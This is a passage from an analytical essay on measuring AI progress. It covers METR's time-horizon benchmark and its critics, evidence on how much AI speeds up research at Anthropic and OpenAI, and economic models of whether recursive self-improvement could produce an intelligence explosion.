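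The obvious remedy is to write longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. The hardest tasks in version 1.1 took about 30 hours. METR pays its testers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and three attempts at each of fifty such tasks would cost at least $1.2 million. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take weeks away from their jobs to do them. METR had already economised in version 1.1 by estimating the human times for 26 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

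METR has also tried a measure that does not depend on passing or failing. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement for the same money. Below that budget, the AI is better value. METR first tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human work, a figure it calls very uncertain. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 made no real progress, GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, and the expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The training process was already highly optimised and the models were older than today's best, but the result shows that an AI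 can have a time horizon of many hours and still find few improvements on a problem that experts have worked on for two years.

### Clean tasks, few testers and a 50% pass mark

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, partly because its tasks rarely penalize a single mistake, involve no other agents, and take place in environments that don't change while the AI works. METR itself listed these differences from real work and scored its tasks for "messiness". In the 2025 results, no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

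METR accepts that AI does worse on messy tasks. It also found that AI performs substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program marks it, since code can pass its tests and still be unfit to use. METR responds that the trend was similar on messy and clean tasks. If so, the benchmark exaggerates what AI can do now but is a fair guide to how fast it is improving. But even the messy tasks in METR's suite are tidier than ordinary office work, so the similar trend is only partial evidence that AI is improving as fast on real work.

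Witkin also suspects models have seen some of the answers. Witkin could trace 35 groups of tasks, of which 11 had public solutions and another 10 were public without solutions. A model may have memorised some of these in training, and nobody can tell how much this contributed to its score.

The human completion times are another source of uncertainty. For the original study, METR had 286 successful attempts at 97 of its main tasks, or about three per task, mostly by people from its employees' professional networks. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slowness, although it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about these times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. A consistent bias as large as the typical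 difference between two testers would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%.

Most of Witkin's points about the testers therefore cast more doubt on the horizons than on the trend. But an error that grows with task length would distort the trend too. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks are too short and AI is improving faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. If METR's staff overestimate how long the untimed tasks would take, AI is improving more slowly than the chart shows. The estimates for the newest models are the most vulnerable to these errors and matter most for a forecast.

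Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, focuses on METR's 50% success threshold. An AI that fails half the time is unreliable, and Marcus notes that AI systems still have plenty of room to improve on METR's tasks if the required success rate is 80% or 95%. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, so it expects similar trends at higher success rates. It does not measure a 99% horizon because that would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

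Under the formula, an AI with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a β of 1 succeeds 95% of the time on tasks of about 50 minutes and 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes. Those figures assume that the curve keeps its shape far from where METR has good data, but they illustrate Marcus's point. How much the failures matter depends on how hard the work is to check. A programmer who can test the result in a minute may be delighted with an agent that solves half of all two-day problems, but a hospital that would have to redo the work to find the mistakes gains much less.

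Marcus also objects that the chart covers only software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other areas, including self-driving and computer use, with less reliable data. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves varied widely in length. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Marcus's other objection is that such growth cannot continue for ever. This is true of almost any exponential trend, but it doesn't help predict when this one will end. When Marcus wrote, the leading horizon was 16 hours, and it has more than doubled since.

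### Success rates on real research work

Naam's objection is harder to answer because it rests on results from inside AI companies. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on the research tasks its staff hand to AI agents. In October, the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

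Success rates varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models and serve them to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. METR's benchmark focuses on software, so the low rate for serving code suggests that the subject isn't the main difficulty. Production code has to fit into a large existing system, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained by design.

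Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The figure is 9 minutes at Google, which published a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Horizons projected from capabilities indices are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google. Naam adds that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October.

Whether the gap is widening depends heavily on the success rate. Applying METR's formula to OpenAI's two figures for each month, and treating the ranges as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives a rough comparison:

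| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. Growth on METR's benchmark was three- to fourfold over a period of the same length. The 80% horizon hardly changed. A curve drawn through two points is weak evidence about 15-minute tasks, but the result matches Naam's figure of 16 minutes. On this reading, OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

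Researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible instructions, which may explain some of the failures. If 15% of requests cannot be completed, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and with a β of 1 this alone cuts its 80% horizon to a quarter. Naam's figure for OpenAI already includes an adjustment for bad requests and faulty tools, which Naam finds barely changes the conclusions.

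Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that its staff may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved. The rise from 23% to 46% overstates the progress if staff learned to avoid tasks the agents do badly, and understates it if they began delegating harder tasks of the same length. In its earlier data, OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether each task had succeeded and left out uncertain cases, so the success rates are estimates.

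METR's best reply to Naam is that the two sets of hours measure different things. Its testers start each task without knowing the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, and Naam estimates that someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. A 40-hour task on METR's scale might then take an OpenAI researcher four hours. GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour horizon is about 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table, so familiarity could explain most of the gap at 50% success if OpenAI's estimates refer to people who know the work. Familiarity cannot explain why the 80% horizon has barely grown.

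Naam is therefore right that a one-week horizon is not the same as a week of an employee's work, and he is right to doubt forecasts that assume reliability on benchmarks carries over to real research. But in the OpenAI data, the success rate on real assignments doubled in seven months, which is evidence against the view that progress is confined to artificial tests.

Progress on work that depends on judgment is even harder to track. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at such work, and METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the models of a year earlier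 were "clearly below the bar". But two ratings a year apart are too few to fit a curve, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. An SAR would need this kind of judgment, so a forecaster cannot predict when one will arrive just by extending the time-horizon chart.

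## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The companies that build AI also use it for their own research. Published estimates of how this affects their speed range from a slight slowdown to a twelvefold gain, largely because people measure different things.

### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Code output is the easiest part of AI research to measure. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers added eight times as many lines a day to the company's software as in 2021–2024. Tom's Hardware reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's code, and Anthropic's October securities filing put the share at over 90% for September.

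The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much it speeds up work. A company where AI writes 90% of the code may produce no more than before, if AI only took over typing that engineers used to do. It may also produce ten times as much, if its engineers write as much as before and AI adds nine times that amount.

Uplift is the factor by which AI raises the output of a person or team across the whole job. Acceleration is the factor by which overall AI progress speeds up. Both can be far smaller than the increase in the amount of code written.

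Suppose a researcher spends half of a five-day week coding and the other half choosing ideas, reading results and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast but doesn't speed up the rest, the 2.5 days of coding shrink to 0.31 and the week's work takes 2.81 days. The uplift is 5 / 2.81, or 1.78. Even if coding took no time, the uplift could not exceed 2.

The company's progress rises by less again, because researchers also need compute for their experiments. A standard way to model this is

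pace of algorithmic progress ∝ (research labour)^*a* × (experiment compute)^(1 − *a*)

If *a* is 0.4 and experiment compute grows no faster than before, an uplift of 1.78 makes algorithms improve 1.78^0.4, or 1.26, times as fast. If better algorithms and larger training runs each normally provide half the growth in effective compute, overall progress is then 0.5 × 1.26 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.13, times as fast, so making coding eight times as fast speeds up overall progress by 13%.

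The same invented shares give these results for other values:

| Uplift of each researcher | Pace of algorithmic progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.78 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 4 | 1.74 | 1.37 |
| 9 | 2.41 | 1.70 |
| 12 | 2.70 | 1.85 |
| 16 | 3.03 | 2.02 |

Much depends on *a*, which nobody has measured well. If *a* were 0.6, a fourfold uplift would be enough for an overall pace of 1.65.

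Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, thinks the code figure implies an uplift larger than 1.78. Kwa (2026) distinguishes coding eight times as fast from producing eight times as much code. The researcher in the example codes eight times as fast but produces only 1.78 times as much, because the rest of the job is no faster. Anthropic's code output rose eightfold, so its staff must have found uses for the extra code, such as running ten versions of an experiment instead of spending a day deciding which one to run. If a new line of code is as good and as concise as an old one, every model Kwa considers gives an uplift above 2. In one common model, where code can partly replace other work and each makes up half the job, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.8.

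The assumption about quality is doubtful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". A reader of Kwa's note described a team that tests more product ideas than it used to but finds good ones about as often. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. By the third quarter, according to Anthropic's filing, code per engineer had passed 45 times its 2024 level, but nobody suggests that research was going anywhere near 45 times as fast.

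### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

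METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data and staff. Zvi reproduces METR's list of the data it received, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the history of algorithmic efficiency in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on a wide range of topics, but not the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant data.

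METR found that scores of Anthropic's models on the company's capabilities index, the AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the fact that METR included new, unreleased Anthropic models.

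METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. That range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about the index and the earlier period that a statistical fit cannot capture. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 (hardly any acceleration) to 2.9.

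METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because new ideas get harder to find and much of past progress came from growing compute, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the assessment on uncutnews.ch. Most of the METR staff on the project came to accept the doubling after seeing the internal evidence, although they still disagreed among themselves. The finding deserves somewhat more trust because it went against their expectations.

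METR tentatively found no major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Zvi notes that outsiders cannot judge this finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

### The share due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Its guess is that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. AI-attributable acceleration is the factor by which AI alone has sped up progress. Using the measured 1.9, it comes to

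1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

The 80% applies only to the extra 0.9, since the company would have gone at the old rate anyway. Lifland and colleagues also get 1.7 from METR's estimates. The figure barely depends on the method. Starting from METR's rounder "about twice" gives 1.8. If the causes multiply one another instead of adding up, the result is 1.9^0.8, or 1.67, from the measured rate and 2^0.8, or 1.74, from the rounder one. (The 1.7 that Anthropic published with Haiku 5.5 is a different quantity, because it covers acceleration from all causes.)

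The inputs matter much more:

| Total acceleration | AI-attributable, if AI caused half | AI-attributable, if AI caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

METR considers all the totals in the table plausible, so a forecaster who puts 1.7 into a model should also try 1.2 and 2.6.

The 80% is the weaker of the two inputs. METR could not compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that had no AI, so it had to rule out other causes and judge how much was left. Compute is one such cause, but a better training method can also change the pace of progress by itself, as reasoning models did. Epoch AI found that, over the past few years, reasoning models brought a one-off jump in ability followed by progress two to three times as fast as that of other models. That change was as large as the one METR found at Anthropic, and it began when AI could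 do far less research. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part when Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, but it thinks AI's contribution has grown since.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

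In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision. The level is less striking than the rise, from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may not judge such work well. Even if it is exact, handing over 26% of the work multiplies researchers' output by only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, when the rest takes as long as before. A doubling of the company's pace would therefore have to come largely from faster work on the other 74%.

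### Reasons for doubt

The most serious problem is that nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check the main evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could redact any non-public information in it. In return, METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

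McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that an explanation of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, and a company that wanted to exaggerate its progress would have had little reason to hide its most persuasive evidence. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and it chose what investors and rivals could read. It also has not released data on real research tasks as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot apply the kind of test that Naam applied to OpenAI.

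The index covers well-specified tasks, on which AI has improved fastest. A model may start improving twice as fast on these tasks while its research taste improves at the old rate. It could still speed up research by running experiments for people with good taste, so the index's focus on well-specified tasks matters less for assessing Anthropic's present pace than for predicting when AI could work alone.

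The earlier period may also have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If so, some of the acceleration is a return to a normal pace. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR suggests that the early scores of Anthropic's models may have understated what they could do, which would make 1.9 too high, or that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make 1.4 misleading. Which explanation is right affects the result more than most of the uncertainty within the index.

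METR may also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work. The estimate is also an average over the year since October 2025, so if Anthropic sped up throughout that year, it was moving faster than that average by the end.

The most dramatic evidence comes from staff reports. The Indian Express reported that employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews. METR considers the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because a gain in one person's productivity doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

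A twelvefold uplift is possible. With the invented shares used above, it gives an overall pace of 1.85, close to METR's measurement, but other shares would give a different answer, so the match does not confirm either figure. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report to argue that risk was low. It cited the small sample, coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of the survey, and people's poor record of judging how much AI helps them. METR has therefore been sceptical of such answers regardless of the conclusion they supported.

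### Anthropic's threshold

The size of the acceleration has consequences for Anthropic's own safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out levels of AI ability at which the company must reconsider its safeguards. One of them is "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", roughly two years of progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, gives the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

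- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- This is plausibly attributable to AI automating research and development rather than to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under 2, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

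A difference as small as 0.03 can decide whether a company has crossed its own threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had by 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR criticised the public report because it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

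By early November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, thinks it already has. The policy's wording favours her view, because Anthropic only has to expect a doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause, which is a lower standard than METR's guess of 80%.

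The choice of baseline makes the case less clear. METR compared the past year with March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic was unusually slow in 2024, the baseline should come from a faster period, and the acceleration could be well below 2. But if AI was already helping substantially by mid-2025, the rate without it was lower than METR's baseline and the acceleration is higher. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands in relation to the policy.

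### Evidence for smaller gains

The best-known evidence against large gains is a randomised trial METR ran in 2025. METR recruited 16 experienced developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they already knew well, and randomly chose which tasks allowed AI tools. The developers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

The slowdown finding is out of date because it came from the tools of early 2025, but the mistaken belief is still relevant. If skilled people can feel faster while working more slowly, a Slack poll at an AI company cannot show how much AI helps.

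METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools and reported in February that developers now appeared to work faster with AI, but that the method had become unreliable. Many developers did not want to give up AI for tasks where they expected it to help most, so they left those tasks out of the trial. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two. The true saving is 24%, but if the developer leaves out those two, the measured saving is only 10%.

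METR (2026) therefore considers its estimate likely to be a lower bound for the developers in the trial. The most enthusiastic users of AI may not have signed up. The bias is limited, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be affected. Part of it may be due to METR cutting the pay from $150 an hour to $50, but interviews and surveys suggested that the main cause was developers' rising expectations of AI. As a result, the randomised method no longer produces clear results, at a time when the effect appears to have become large.

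METR's "expenditure horizon" test gives a more recent reason for caution, because even the best model improved a training program by only about 1.5%. Anthropic found much larger gains on a similar internal test, in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. According to Tom's Hardware, Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast.

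The most likely reason for the contrast is how much room for improvement each program had. Volunteers had already heavily optimised the program in METR's test. Anthropic's starting code must have been far from optimal, since a model made it 52 times as fast. AI companies have both kinds of code. The code for a researcher's new experiment may be inefficient and easy to speed up, whereas engineers have spent years tuning the software for the largest training runs. Speeding up experiments saves researchers' time, but even a 1% gain on a very large training run can be worth many times the $10,000 that METR allowed for each attempt.

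After reports that Mythos had made Anthropic's staff four times as productive, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued against taking such claims literally. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where the company would be equally happy to keep its AI or to lose it and have technical staff who do four hours' work in every hour without tiring. The speedup must apply to meetings, thinking and writing as well as to code. Greenblatt thought such an uplift very unlikely, and would have expected superintelligence much sooner if it were real.

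Ordinary productivity claims leave out much of what this definition covers. An engineer who finishes a program four times as fast may still wait a day for a colleague's decision or for an experiment to finish. People may also count work they wouldn't have bothered to do without AI, such as a neat chart for a minor result. The chart took a tenth of the usual time, but the company might not have paid even a tenth of the usual price for it.

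Greenblatt's forecast for the pace of progress was nonetheless too low if METR is right. According to Zvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, well short of 1.7. With the invented shares above, a factor of 1.7 requires a ninefold uplift, more than double the one Greenblatt found implausible for Mythos. The newer internal models may help that much. But compute may limit research less than the example assumes, in which case a much smaller uplift would be enough, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR guesses. There isn't enough public evidence to tell which explanation is right. Still, it is hard to argue that AI barely sped up progress, because Anthropic's progress would then have doubled for reasons that METR failed to find in eleven weeks of looking.

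## The argument for an intelligence explosion

METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. In an intelligence explosion, each speed-up would cause the next. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting this in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

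It might not. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the process can stall if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, the successor manages a further 5%, the next 2.5%, and so on. Every machine improves on its designer, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. The modern form of the argument therefore needs more premises:

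1. AI can do AI research.
2. More research effort produces better AI.
3. Better AI supplies more research effort.
4. Improvements do not get harder to find so quickly that the loop dies out.
5. A fixed stock of hardware does not stop the loop.

This version of the argument requires less than Good's machine, because only ability at AI research feeds back into the loop. An SAR could be very bad at law or medicine. The first premise is already partly true, though people still choose most of the research directions. Few people dispute the second. The third follows almost directly from arithmetic, because a developer that halves the computing power each AI researcher needs can run twice as many on the same chips. Most of the disagreement is about the last two premises.

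### A model of the loop

Economists use a standard equation for research of any kind. Let *A* be the level of AI software, in units where a doubling is worth as much as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Let *R* be research effort and *c* a constant. Then

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If it is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 1.5 (2^0.6) times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If it is 0.5, the same effort produces growth only about 0.7 times as fast after each doubling of *A*.

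Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *A*^(λ − β)

Each doubling then takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, which is usually written as *r* = λ/β > 1.

Here are four cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months:

| β | *r* | Each doubling compared with the last | First ten doublings | All later doublings included |
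|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 19% shorter | 28 months | 32 months |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 45 months | 90 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | Same length | 60 months | No limit |
| 0.75 | 0.8 | 11% longer | 100 months | No limit |

Each finite total in the last column is the sum of an infinite series. With β at 0.5, for example, the sum is 6 / (1 − 0.933), or about 90 months, at which point software quality becomes infinite under the equation.

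The equation would stop holding long before then. No algorithm will ever run a top scientist's mind on a pocket calculator. Some parts of the software are already close to their limit. If a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, engineers can at most double its speed on that chip. The equation also eventually predicts doublings that take less time than running an experiment or training a model. It is a reasonable guide only to the first several doublings. Over those, an *r* slightly above 1 makes a modest difference. Ten doublings take 45 months with an *r* of 1.2 and 60 months with no acceleration.

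### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from past data, because it is also the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. They divide the growth rate of software by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance has fallen about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Before rounding, this gives

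*r* = ln(2.51) / ln(2.36) = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Several other groups have published estimates. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, made one in 2025. Davidson made another with a co-author: Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*. Two more come from Epoch AI, one by Ege Erdil and colleagues in 2024 and one by Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Tadepalli compares them:

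| Estimate | Evidence | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
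| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | – | 1–4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The adjustments made to these estimates add to the doubt. Davidson and Houlden begin with a measured 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run. They then cut it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer make the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by the time AI can do the research. Each step is sensible, but none of the multipliers is well measured, and together they move the figure far above the threshold and most of the way back. Ho and Whitfill conclude that the whole debate relies on weaker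 data than most people realise.

Tadepalli objects more fundamentally to the single number because the standard equation treats quality and quantity as interchangeable, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI gets out of each chip on tasks it can already do) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). Both have to improve fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research if only efficiency improves, and a developer whose AI improves only in capability spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining extra workers.

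To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's suite, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. On this measure the returns to research are 3.45, well above 1, while the returns for efficiency are the 1.07 given above. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli stresses that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on how the ranges were chosen. The simulations are more useful for showing that efficiency growth matters most. No simulation in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

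Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and end up with the same uncertainty. They estimate that each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index must make research about 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They then take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Mythos Preview, which is probably too high, and spread it over the 16 points that Claude models had gained since early 2025. This gives 4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09, or about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it is getting stronger.

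The 15% threshold, however, is based on algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. Epoch AI's best guess is ten times a year. With that rate, the same formula gives a threshold of about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. The conclusion therefore depends on which estimate of this poorly measured growth rate is used.

### How much progress in one year

Davidson and Houlden also estimate how far a software-only explosion would go. Their simulation starts when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally able AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but progress speeds up by much less, partly because they give labour only half the weight in research and experiment compute the other half. After allowing for duplicated work, the thirtyfold increase in numbers contributes a factor of 30^0.3, or 2.8. The thirtyfold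 increase in thinking speed contributes 30^0.5, or 5.5, so together they make software progress 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden use a more cautious middle value of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easy improvements.

Davidson and Houlden also need an upper limit on how far software can improve. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ operations a second for the 10⁹ seconds of a thirty-year upbringing, or 10²⁴ in total. If a developer needs 10²⁸ operations to train an AI researcher, training could become 10,000 times as efficient before it matched the brain. The brain is probably far from optimal, since people spend little of their lives studying their own field and evolution was limited to slow, bulky cells. Davidson and Houlden guess that software could improve by a total factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶, and they call this estimate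 one of the weakest parts of the model.

With these inputs, they estimate a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten. By "years of progress" they mean progress at recent rates from software and hardware combined. Three years separated GPT-2 from the first ChatGPT. By their rough conversion, six years of progress would turn 30,000 expert-level AI researchers into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before.

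Most of this speed comes from the initial eightfold speed-up, not from the loop. If every input takes its middle value, the model's formula gives a first doubling of about 11 days. The ninth takes about 10 days, and later doublings take longer because the model lowers *r* as software approaches its ceiling. The first year brings roughly 26 doublings, or a little over three years of progress. In this case, the loop adds hardly any acceleration and mainly keeps the initial speed-up from fading. Even if *r* starts at 0.8, so that every doubling takes longer than the last, the first year brings about 15 doublings, or nearly two years of progress. Whether *r* exceeds 1 therefore matters less for the first year than how much AI researchers speed up the work when they arrive.

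Other writers' views are further apart. Davidson and Houlden put only about a 20% chance on an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion could improve algorithms much more than tenfold, or three to four doublings. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on recursive self-improvement, thought an explosion could take anywhere from seconds to years. That range predates modern AI, and today's models take far too long to train for the shortest times to be credible.

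### Whether a shortage of compute would stop it

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend. Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. AI systems that do research also need chips to run, which leaves fewer for their experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coders had grown 100-fold in six months.

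METR saw no sign that a compute shortage would seriously slow Anthropic over the next year, but Anthropic's compute is still growing. A software-only intelligence explosion would have to continue on fixed hardware shared by far more researchers.

How much this matters depends on how easily research labour can substitute for compute. Better or more numerous researchers can catch bugs before a run starts, test an idea on a smaller model, or stop a failing experiment early. Economists describe such trade-offs with the equation

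*R* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

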